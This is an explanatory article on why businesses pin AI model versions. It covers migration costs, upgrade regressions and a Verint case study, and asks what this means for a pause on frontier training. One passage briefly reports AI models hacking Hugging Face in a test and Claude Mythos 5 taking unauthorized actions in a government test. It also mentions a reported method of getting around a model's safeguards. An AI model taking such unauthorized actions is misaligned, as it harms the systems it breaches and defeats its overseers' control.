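# Pinned AI model versions in business, and what they show about dependence on upgrades

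## How businesses use AI models, and what a training-only pause would stop

Businesses that build software on an AI model usually rent access to it from a vendor. Vendors release new versions several times a year and withdraw old ones. Many customers fix their software to one dated version, which engineers call pinning, and switch late, sometimes only when the vendor is about to shut that version off. Pinning also matters for AI policy, because some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI want to halt the training of new frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) while existing models keep running. How much such a halt would hurt businesses depends partly on how much they rely on upgrading to better models.

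### Training a model and running it

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. In post-training, developers adjust them further so that the model follows instructions, writes working code or operates other software. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. The result is a file. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

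Running the model, or inference, means passing text through the finished weights to get an answer. This doesn't change the weights.

Training a frontier model takes far more equipment than running one copy of it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, says that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the model. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A vendor with many customers runs a great many copies of a model, so serving them also takes a lot of computing. But a company could stop training and continue to serve the models it already has.

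### Four ways to reach a model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companies that train models from "inference providers", which run them on their own computers and sell the output. Some companies do both. Business customers can get access to a model in four main ways.

The most direct way for a business to use a model is through the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Demirer and colleagues describe API access as the most common way for enterprises to adopt AI. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that enterprise spending on API access rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025.

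A business can also access AI models through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's, often because it already keeps its data there. The models are largely the same. For example, Claude Platform on AWS offers the same Claude models under the same names as Anthropic's own API, according to AWS's *Available models*. Withdrawal dates can differ because some cloud companies set their own.

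Many businesses use AI models only through software they buy, such as a customer-service or accounting program, and the software company sends the requests to the model vendor. How much control the buyer has over the model version varies. Make, which sells tools for automating office tasks, lets customers choose the model. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, it warned them that automations still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. A customer of the programming platform Replit had less information and had to ask, in the forum post *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, whether the product used a fixed version or one that would change. Whether the customer's project might break within months depended on the answer.

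The last route is for businesses to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on their own or rented machines. Businesses that don't want to manage the hardware can pay a specialist provider to run the model for them. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 inference providers by late 2025, up from 27 early that year, and most of them served open models.

### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

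In an invented example, a dental practice wants software to answer its phone. In autumn 2025 a developer builds it on gpt-realtime-mini, a small voice model that OpenAI released on 6 October. For each call, the software sends OpenAI the caller's speech, the model's name, written instructions (opening hours, how to book, what never to promise) and a key that identifies the account. OpenAI's servers run the named model and send speech back. OpenAI bills by the token, which for text is about three quarters of an English word.

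To pin the model, the developer uses its longer name, gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06, which refers to a snapshot, a dated release that does not change. The shorter name, gpt-realtime-mini, is an alias that OpenAI may point to a newer snapshot when it chooses.

OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company released a second snapshot on 15 December 2025 and moved the alias to it on 13 January 2026. If the practice's software used the alias, the phone line switched models that day without any change to the code. Callers might have had a smoother conversation, noticed no difference, or had trouble because the new model did not follow an instruction that the old one had followed. If the software pinned the October snapshot instead, the model stayed the same in January. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists that snapshot's shutdown on 23 July 2026, and from that day every request naming it failed. The recommended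 replacement, gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, had been released 17 days earlier.

OpenAI had announced the withdrawal in April. The announcement is called the deprecation, the shutdown is called the retirement, and the time between them is called the notice period. Each vendor has its own rules for the notice period.

An alias delays this kind of break but doesn't prevent it, because it spares a customer only the small moves within a family of models, not the move to the next family. OpenAI plans to retire the whole gpt-realtime-mini family in January 2027. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, it retired the undated alias along with the dated name, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and software that still requests a retired model from Anthropic gets a 404 ("not found") error.

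A model's name doesn't reliably show whether a customer has a fixed version or one that changes. According to one list in the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, the alias gpt-4o still pointed to a snapshot from August 2024 in late 2025, although OpenAI had released a newer one in November 2024. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that it refers to one fixed snapshot. Google Cloud offers aliases that always follow the latest stable Gemini model. Microsoft's Azure customers choose whether their model upgrades whenever the default version changes, upgrades only when the current version retires, or never upgrades automatically and stops working at retirement.

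The behaviour of a pinned model can still change. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed under a given name but can change the systems around them, including the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and this occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. Such changes can also bring customers improvements without a new model. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster with the same weights, and in March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 handled image inputs, which improved some results.

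Programmers also pin versions of ordinary software, and they have much more control over those versions than customers have over a pinned AI model. A developer who pins version 2.3 of a software library, a package of ready-made code for tasks such as drawing charts, can keep a copy. The copy goes on working even if the library's author releases version 3.0 or abandons the project. Nobody fixes the old copy's security holes, and newer systems may stop supporting it, but the developer decides when to stop using it.

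The vendor of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers, and the customer has only the model's name. Each old model takes up capacity on those computers, and Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new releases. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that a provider's update can also change an application's behaviour across all its prompts without producing any error. Pinning removes most of that risk but does not reduce the risk that the vendor will withdraw the model. OpenAI says customers may in some cases be able to keep access after a shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity with its sales team.

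Open-weight models are the exception, because a business that has downloaded one can keep it, as it can a software library. But most use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, was of closed models, which customers can't keep. Demirer and colleagues found that open models consistently accounted for less than 30% of tokens there, even though they cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence.

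### What a training-only pause would cover

A training-only pause stops the training of new frontier models but lets vendors keep serving existing ones and customers keep using them. The idea became widely known through a 2023 open letter, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so GPT-4 itself could stay in service. Barnett describes a government-enforced version that would ban training runs above a set size but allow existing systems to keep running, on the assumption that those systems are not catastrophically dangerous.

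Any such pause would stop new large training runs, but proposals differ on what counts as large. Size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations in a run (FLOP). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a specific limit. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the lowest limit. A pause could also use a measure other than computation. *AI breakout time* mentions freezing each company at its present level, or letting the laggards catch up with the leader and go no further. The choice would affect customers, because under the second rule a weaker vendor could keep releasing upgrades for a while.

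It is harder to say whether a training-only pause would stop further training of existing models, known as post-training. If the pause allowed it, vendors could keep improving their models and sell the results as new snapshots. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a safety reason for covering more than large training runs: much of the danger will probably come from post-training or from running existing models.

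Customers do some training of their own, called fine-tuning, to adapt a model to their documents or house style. It takes a comparatively tiny amount of computation, so a limit on the size of training runs would not normally affect it, but a ban on all training would stop it. This difference may soon not matter for some customers, because OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. Existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, although the models they have already tuned will run until the underlying model is retired.

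Small, cheap models raise a similar problem. Vendors often make them by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. A generous limit on computation would allow many of them, but a freeze on all new models would stop them and so remove one source of falling prices. Prices can also fall on existing models, as when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after releasing it.

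Vendors can often make security fixes, such as blocking a newly discovered misuse, by changing the filters around a model without changing its weights. If the weakness is in the weights, a lasting repair may require more training, and the drafters of a pause would have to either make an exception for that training or accept relying on filters.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some AI training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in a British government test, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but continued smaller-scale training, according to its *Pacing model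 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that work on customer products continued. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and then resumed most of it, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These pauses provide almost no evidence of how customers would cope with a training-only pause, because they were partial and short. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing its pause, so customers had little time to notice the lack of an upgrade.

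Unlike a training-only pause, a ban on use takes away models that customers already have. According to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let US officials order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm.

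In a hold on release, the vendor restricts who gets a finished model. Semafor reported that OpenAI did this when it limited GPT-6 Astra at first to businesses, to give them time to fix vulnerabilities. The vendor can keep training a stronger model during a hold. A training-only pause would stop that training, but the vendor could still release models it had already finished, so customers might keep getting upgrades for some months. Legislators can also combine the measures. The bill announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, would ban both the development and the deployment of superintelligent AI and temporarily pause other advanced development.

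On the first day of a training-only pause, nothing would change for the dental practice with the pinned phone line. Its software would send the same model name and reach the same snapshot. The practice would find only later that the better model it might have moved to had never been made. Businesses that upgrade late already go months, sometimes longer, without the newest models. Does that show that customers could do without new models?

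## Two kinds of dependence, and what staying on an old version can reveal

Late upgrading alone does not show why a business stayed on an old model. The new one may be no use to it, or may be useful but not worth the trouble of moving. American steelmakers, for example, were slow to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance developed in 1949. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) reports that the first major US producer waited until 1964 to adopt the furnace, yet by 1980 it accounted for 80% of the country's steel capacity. It would have been wrong to conclude in 1960 that the industry had no use for it.

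### Two definitions

A business's dependence on existing capability is what it would lose if someone switched off the models now in use. Its upgrade dependence is what it would lose if those models stayed but no better ones arrived. To make this exact, take a fixed period, say three years, and compare the business's profit in three situations:

- O: all AI models are off, and the business falls back on staff or older software.
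- K: the business keeps access to every model that exists today but gets nothing better.
- P: progress continues, and the business pays for any migrations it chooses or has to make.

Dependence on existing capability is K − O, and upgrade dependence is P − K.

K includes models that the business hasn't moved to yet, so a firm three versions behind when a training-only pause begins could still move to the newest one. O assumes that every model becomes unavailable. Retiring a single snapshot is therefore a poor test of K − O, because the customer can usually move to another model and loses only the cost of migration. The length of the period also matters, because a switch-off does harm from the first day, while upgrade dependence starts near zero and grows as the missing improvements add up.

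A business can have one kind of dependence without the other. The dental practice with the pinned phone line would lose its receptionist if the model were switched off, but it would lose very little if no better model arrived. A start-up that wanted to sell fully automatic bookkeeping would be in the opposite position if no current model could do the work reliably enough. It would have no customers to lose in a switch-off, but it couldn't start trading without a better model. A company selling a coding assistant may have both kinds of dependence, if its subscribers pay for what the assistant does now and renew because they expect it to improve. A bakery that occasionally asks a chatbot to word a poster has little of either.

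### When it pays to move

A business that weighs its costs moves to a new version when the expected gain over that version's useful life exceeds the cost and risk of migration:

g × L > C + R

Here g is the extra value per month, L is the number of months the business expects to use the new version, C is the cost of migration and R is an allowance for risk, such as a regression that testing misses. Economists call C a switching cost. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) defines this as a cost that arises whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to its current seller that it would have to repeat for a new one. Prompts and tests tuned to one model are such investments, even when the new version comes from the same vendor.

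If a business follows this rule and stays on its pinned version, its gain from moving is at most C + R. That gain may still be well above zero, even though the net gain, after subtracting C + R, is zero or less.

A hypothetical firm's customer-service software handles 1,000,000 requests a month. Its pinned model resolves 80% of them, and each resolved request is worth $0.50, so the model brings in $400,000 a month. A new release would resolve 80.5%. The extra 5,000 requests would be worth $2,500 a month, or $30,000 over the 12 months the firm expects to use the release. Migration costs $60,000, so the firm keeps its pinned model. Each later release raises the resolution rate by another half a percentage point, and the firm can skip any number of releases and still pay for only one migration when it upgrades.

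| Releases behind | Extra value per month | Extra value over 12 months | After paying $60,000 to migrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $30,000 | −$30,000 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 3 | $7,500 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |

If the firm counts only migration costs, it breaks even after two releases and comes out ahead after three. If it also wants a margin of $40,000, in case something breaks or a better version comes out soon after it moves, it needs a gain of more than $100,000 and waits for the fourth release.

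Economic theory gives reasons for such a margin. Hoppe's survey describes a model by Farzin and colleagues in which a firm doesn't know when better technology will arrive or how good it will be. If the firm can adopt only once, it should wait for a larger improvement than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would require. Later work extended this to firms that can switch several times. In a model by Balcer and Lippman, a firm may delay adopting the current technology when it learns that an improvement is coming. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical evidence that expected improvements strongly influence buyers. So some customers may stay on an old model because they expect a much better one soon.

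### What the example implies for a pause

Suppose a pause on all better models, including improved versions of existing ones, begins when the firm is one release behind. The $2,500 a month that the firm forgoes by keeping its old version is not a cost of the pause, because the newer release already exists and the firm has chosen not to adopt it.

The pause does prevent the upgrade the firm would have made after the fourth release. That upgrade was worth $120,000 over 12 months, or $60,000 after migration costs. If releases come every four months, the firm would have upgraded a year into the pause, so it loses nothing before then. After that it misses out on $10,000 a month, and more later if it would have upgraded again.

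Switching the old model off would immediately cost the firm up to $400,000 a month, or less if staff or simpler software could handle some of the requests. The monthly loss could be 40 times the $10,000 that the firm would miss out on in the second year of a pause.

A pause would also increase L, because with no better version on the way, the firm could expect to use the existing release for longer than 12 months. At $2,500 a month, the release would recover its $60,000 migration cost in 24 months. After 40 months, it would also have covered the $40,000 margin. A long pause might therefore lead some firms to upgrade to the last version available.

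All this depends on the releases being small. A model that raised the resolution rate from 80% to 90% would be worth $50,000 a month, and the firm would switch to it immediately. Nobody could have predicted that from its record of ignoring half-point releases. Probably the biggest weakness in arguing from pinning to a pause is that a customer's past choices put an upper limit only on the value of models that vendors have already released, while a pause stops models that nobody has tried.

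### Old engines and old models

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied a similar decision. Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, chose when to replace bus engines. Replacement cost $9,499 on the newer buses. Across the whole fleet, the engines he replaced had run for an average of over five years and more than 200,000 miles. In May 1985, 21 of the 48 buses bought in 1979 still had their original engines, and they averaged about 250,000 miles. Rust's estimates imply that Zurcher expected each of these 21 buses to cost about $188 a month more to maintain than a bus with a new engine. He could therefore have known that new engines would be cheaper to run and still kept the old ones.

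The comparison with AI models is limited because engines wear out, whereas a snapshot falls behind only when better models appear or the work changes. During a pause, the gap would stop growing.

A manager may replace engines late because replacement is expensive or because he cares little about the future, and Rust could not measure precisely how much weight Zurcher gave to future costs. Similarly, a firm that pins a model for two years may face an expensive migration or may simply not be looking ahead. Engine prices had also hardly varied, so a simple comparison of prices and replacements would have shown little about what Zurcher would do at another price. Data on model use have the same weakness if migration costs barely changed during the period they cover.

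### Inertia or satisfaction

A business is satisfied with its old model if it would choose that model again even if switching were free. It stays through inertia if it would prefer a newer model but cost, risk or lack of attention holds it back. A table of model usage can't distinguish the two, because it shows only that the business still uses the old model.

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, uses urns to explain the statistical problem. Suppose each person has an urn with a different mix of red and black balls, and repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. People who have often drawn red will tend to keep drawing red, but only because their urns hold more red balls. If everyone instead starts with the same mix and adds extra red balls after each red draw, past draws do change future ones. Heckman calls this true state dependence, and calls the similar pattern in the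 first case spurious state dependence.

Satisfied firms are likely to stay on the old model from the beginning. Firms that stay out of inertia become more likely to do so as they build prompts, code and tests around the model. Heckman includes fixed entry costs among the causes of true state dependence, and migration costs work in a similar way.

Confusing the two can lead to mistakes in either direction. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, estimates that didn't properly account for lasting differences between the women greatly overstated how much past work led to present work. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026), on grocery shopping, warns of the opposite mistake, in which models that ignore habit tend to attribute its effects to low sensitivity to price. An analyst who ignored migration costs could similarly conclude that businesses don't much care about better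 models.

Separating the explanations requires histories of the same customers over time, so usage shares at one moment aren't enough. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found older open-weight models still in use after newer releases. They called this consistent with inertia but said a stronger claim would need evidence such as usage tracked from each release date, or the rate at which groups of customers switch models. Economists have methods for analyzing such data. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) applies one to 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 households, estimating the effect of the previous purchase while allowing each household its own lasting tastes. Vendors that bill by account and model should have the records for a similar study.

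### Four hard cases

Some firms keep their current products on pinned models while planning new ones around models that don't exist yet. Imagine a software company that keeps its invoice reader on a two-year-old snapshot while ten engineers build an assistant that needs a more reliable model. Its usage records show only the old snapshot, but its hiring and product plans show that it depends heavily on upgrades.

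Other firms upgrade only because they have to. Microsoft's *Working with models* describes an Azure setting that upgrades a model when its current version is retired. A customer who deliberately picks this setting may not want a better model. Such a firm can look up to date without depending on upgrades. If a pause led vendors to keep old versions running for longer, the firm would save the cost of some migrations.

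A firm that needs to keep level with its rivals is harder to classify. Hoppe describes a model by Reinganum of two competing firms, in which one firm's adoption of a new technology lowers the other's profit. Suppose two travel websites have AI assistants. If one gets a better model, it wins bookings from the other. If both do, they may split the same bookings as before, and each has paid for a migration. In that extreme case, a pause that applies to both sites does them no harm and may save them money. (In Reinganum's model the technology also cuts costs, so both firms end up better off.) But a pause that binds only one site's vendor could hurt that site badly. How much such a firm needs upgrades therefore depends on whether the pause also covers its rivals.

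Finally, a firm may leave old tasks on a pinned model and give new tasks to new models. Madison's bus company did something similar when it moved older buses to charter work and low-mileage routes. In this case it makes sense to measure dependence task by task and add up the losses, since the old tasks may use most of the tokens while the new ones account for nearly all of the upgrade dependence.

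### Observations that would tell them apart

*Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (Handel, 2014) separates inertia from satisfaction using the health plan choices of about 8,000 employees at a large American firm. The firm replaced most of its plans and made everyone choose again, which showed what people wanted without a default. When premiums for the plans with fuller coverage later rose by $2,000, that year's new employees were much less likely to choose those plans than nearly identical employees who had joined a year earlier and could stay in them by default. Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

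Business use of AI offers similar comparisons, along with some more direct tests of each kind of dependence:

- The model a business picks for a new project. There are few old prompts or tests to redo, so a firm that keeps old software on an old model but starts new work on the newest one is probably held back by inertia. If it picks the old model again, it is more likely to be satisfied, although it may just want fewer models to maintain.
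- The replacement it picks at retirement. It has to migrate anyway, so most of the cost drops out of the choice. Paying extra for the most capable model suggests that improvement matters to it. This test isn't clean, because some replacements need less rework than others and many customers may just follow the vendor's recommendation.
- Whether it moves when migration becomes cheaper, for instance because of better testing tools. A wave of upgrades would point to inertia.
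- What it pays to stay. Amazon's cloud platform keeps some old models available for an extra period in which, according to AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle*, users should expect higher prices. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a blog post, gives the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A customer that pays a surcharge of $5,000 a month for six months values the delay at $30,000 or more. That puts a floor under the value of staying, but the reason could be a costly migration or a real preference for the old model.
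- What it loses when models suddenly become unavailable. This comes closest to measuring dependence on existing capability, provided the business can't just switch to another vendor. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is a weak test, since customers had barely started using the model.
- What it does when an expected release is late or disappointing. Cancelled products, lost customers or lower spending would be direct evidence of upgrade dependence. If nothing changes for a year or two, that is evidence against it, at least over that period.

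To turn the first three comparisons into dollar amounts, an analyst would also need to know what migration costs.

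## Why businesses fix a version, and what changing it costs

A developer can replace one model name with another in a minute, but most of the work in a migration is finding out what the new model does differently and fixing whatever that breaks. Pinning a version lets a business postpone this work, along with the approval that some businesses need from their own risk staff or a regulator.

### How a better model breaks a working application

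Developers usually write prompts by trial and error, adjusting the wording until a particular model's answers are good enough. The finished prompt relies on quirks in that model's behavior that the developers may never have noticed.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Tursio, whose software turns plain-English questions into database queries. Tursio had built the software on GPT-4-32k, which filled in steps that the prompt left unstated. GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions. If a question mentioned "the last three months", for example, GPT-4.1 left out the step that sorts results by date. OpenAI had warned in its guide that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and infers less. Many customers would count that as an improvement, but it broke prompts that relied on the old model to infer missing steps.

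The format of an answer can matter as much as its content, because another program often has to read it. Tursio also tried GPT-4.5-preview, which sometimes added remarks such as "could not find". These would hardly have bothered a person, but Tursio's software couldn't interpret them.

A new model may also decline requests the old one answered. Badagi and colleagues warn that newer models may apply safety limits more aggressively. How often this happens probably depends on the subject. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, counted only 10 refusals in 135,000 answers from three recent OpenAI models, but their test questions weren't meant to provoke refusals.

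Longer answers cost more because vendors bill by the token. On one of Xu and Wu's tests, average output rose 48%, from 982 tokens with GPT-5.5 to 1,453 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the increase came from a minority of very long answers. Counting input and output together, the median request grew only from 992 tokens to 1,118, while the 95th percentile grew from 3,339 to 5,613. A customer who checked a few typical requests would have underestimated the new bill. An upgrade can also shorten answers, as when GPT-5.5 used about half as many output tokens as GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics problems.

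The new model may be slower or cost more per token. It may also reject settings that the old one accepted. For example, none of the three models that Xu and Wu tested accepts temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. An application that sends a temperature with every request needs a code change before it can use these models.

These problems multiply in products that call a model many times. In an example from Badagi and colleagues, a single question passes through a safety check, a classifier, a rewriting step, an answering step and a formatting step, each with its own prompt to retest. Tursio's software makes 33 calls per query on average. If each of 33 calls went wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 28% of queries would contain at least one error.

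### Gains and losses within one upgrade

An upgrade can raise the average score and still cause regressions, because the average shows only the balance of gains and losses. To count both, Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026, changing only the model's name in each request. They studied the upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol.

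They used 900 items from three public tests: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 tasks from IFBench that check whether a model follows precise instructions. Each model answered every item 50 times, because a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

An item counted as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points, for example from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 35, and if chance was an unlikely explanation for the drop. Xu and Wu judged the second condition with a standard statistical test (Fisher's exact test), corrected for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of items at once. Reliable improvements had to meet the same conditions in the other direction. As a check, Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between the two models 1,000 times, repeated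 the procedure, and found no reliable changes.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
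| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. Where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items still got reliably worse. The highest figure comes from the instruction tasks in the move to GPT-5.5, where 34 of the 300 tasks improved and 25 got worse. A business whose work resembled those 25 tasks would have been better off with the older model.

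The effect of changing versions also depends on the customer's own software. IFBench scores the instruction tasks in two ways. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as it arrived, while loose scoring first makes small surface changes, such as removing the asterisks that mark bold type. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04, so nearly all of the decline was in exact formatting. That would be a real problem for a customer whose software needs the answer in one precise form, but a customer whose software tolerates small variations would barely notice it.

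Many developers will test a new model by running their old test cases through it once. Xu and Wu simulated this by picking one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. Of the 202 reliable regressions across all the comparisons, only 87 showed up as a change from a right answer to a wrong one, so a single run would have missed more than half. It would also have shown 88 other apparent regressions, about half of its total, that were unfounded or impossible to confirm.

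The 8.3% isn't an estimate for ordinary business software. Xu and Wu chose tests that these models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because items that every model always gets right show no difference between versions. Sorting emails into five folders may be so easy for all three models that an upgrade changes nothing. Xu and Wu cite an evaluation closer to business use, in which the testing company Toloka ran 711 enterprise workflows on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and also found regressions on individual tasks.

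Xu and Wu credit a 2023 paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou with early large-scale evidence that the behaviour of GPT models changed between dated snapshots.

### Verint replaces Claude 3 Haiku

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, replaced a model that its vendor was about to withdraw. Verint's product answers questions from documents, mainly for call-centre staff during customer conversations. It handles 5.3 million chats a month in six world regions and had been in commercial use for more than two years. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small and fairly cheap model, and Verint considered the quality sufficient for its business. The company wanted a replacement that was no worse, no slower and not much more expensive.

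It chose in six steps:

1. Select models that have passed the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost, and that are available where customers need them. Eleven models got this far.
2. Drop any that can't keep to the required output format. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models failed here. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had similar trouble, but adding examples to the prompt fixed it.
3. Run the rest on test questions, count how often each replies that it doesn't know, and compare its correctness with Claude 3 Haiku's.
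4. Drop models that are less accurate, much slower or much more likely to say they don't know. Amazon's Nova Micro and Nova Lite and Google's Gemma 3 27B went because Verint couldn't be confident that they improved on the old model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate but took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to respond, against 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model.
5. Check the style. Verint dropped the version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before answering, because 7.5% of its answers on one test broke the style rules, compared with 2.1% without reasoning.
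6. From what remains, pick a set of models that covers every region and type of input at a good price.

Measuring correctness in the third step was the hardest part technically. Verint used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to grade the answers, since people would have taken too long. To find out how far they could trust this automated grader, three assessors graded 146 answers themselves without seeing its verdicts. On Verint's own test questions, the grader accepted about 90% of the answers that people thought correct, but also about 38% of those they thought wrong. If right and wrong answers were equally common, an accepted answer would have a 71% chance of being right:

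0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) ≈ 0.71

Verint therefore simulated many possible error rates for the grader and worked out a range for the true difference between each candidate and Claude 3 Haiku, rather than relying on the raw scores. The human grades also contained errors. In one case, someone married to a pensioner asked whether a cap on welfare benefits applied to them, and an assessor misread the source text and accepted a wrong answer.

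Five models remained at the last step. The table shows their gains in correctness over Claude 3 Haiku on Verint's own questions and on a public test, HotpotQA.

| Model | Price tier | Gain, Verint's questions (points) | Gain, HotpotQA (points) | Regions covered, of four outside the US | Processes files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | High | 12.8 | 8.2 | 1 | Yes |
| Nova Pro | High | 5.6 | 6.8 | 2 | Yes |
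| Nova 2 Lite | Middle | 4.9 | 4.8 | 1 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | Low | 9.8 | 6.4 | 4 | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Middle | 9.1 | 5.6 | 1 | No |

Verint made Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, its main replacement and chose Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's cheaper models, for work that involves files. Neither was a frontier model. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most correct answers, but it cost more and covered only one of the four regions.

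Verint seems to have little need for the most capable models, and its choice when Claude 3 Haiku was retired is better evidence of this than its long stay on that model. But Verint still had something to gain from better models than Claude 3 Haiku, whose quality had seemed "sufficient", even though it started looking only because it had to. The replacements answered more questions correctly in roughly half the time, and the main one was also cheaper. The gains are uncertain because the tests were small (for Qwen3-32B on Verint's questions, the 90% range is 4.2 to 16.2 points), but all the results favor the replacements.

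### How much rewriting a new model needs

Verint also tried to improve its prompt for Nova 2 Lite. Its engineers rewrote the prompt by hand following Amazon's advice, ran it through Amazon's automatic prompt optimizer, and used a research tool called MIPROv2 that searches for better wording. No version was clearly better than the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. Amazon's optimizer made answers on HotpotQA slightly worse. MIPROv2 reduced errors on Verint's own questions, partly by making the model say "I don't know" more often, but did not reduce them on HotpotQA.

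Tursio had the opposite experience. Its old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Part of that gap arose because Tursio had spent two years adjusting its prompts to pass those tests on the old model. The tests measured compatibility with GPT-4-32k, so doing something better would not have raised a new model's score. But the failures were still real mistakes, such as treating data as dates because a column was named TIMES_LATE.

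Tursio first moved to GPT-4.5-preview, then had to move again to GPT-4.1 when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5-preview too. The engineers replaced short prompts with detailed ones containing formatting rules and worked examples, and some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

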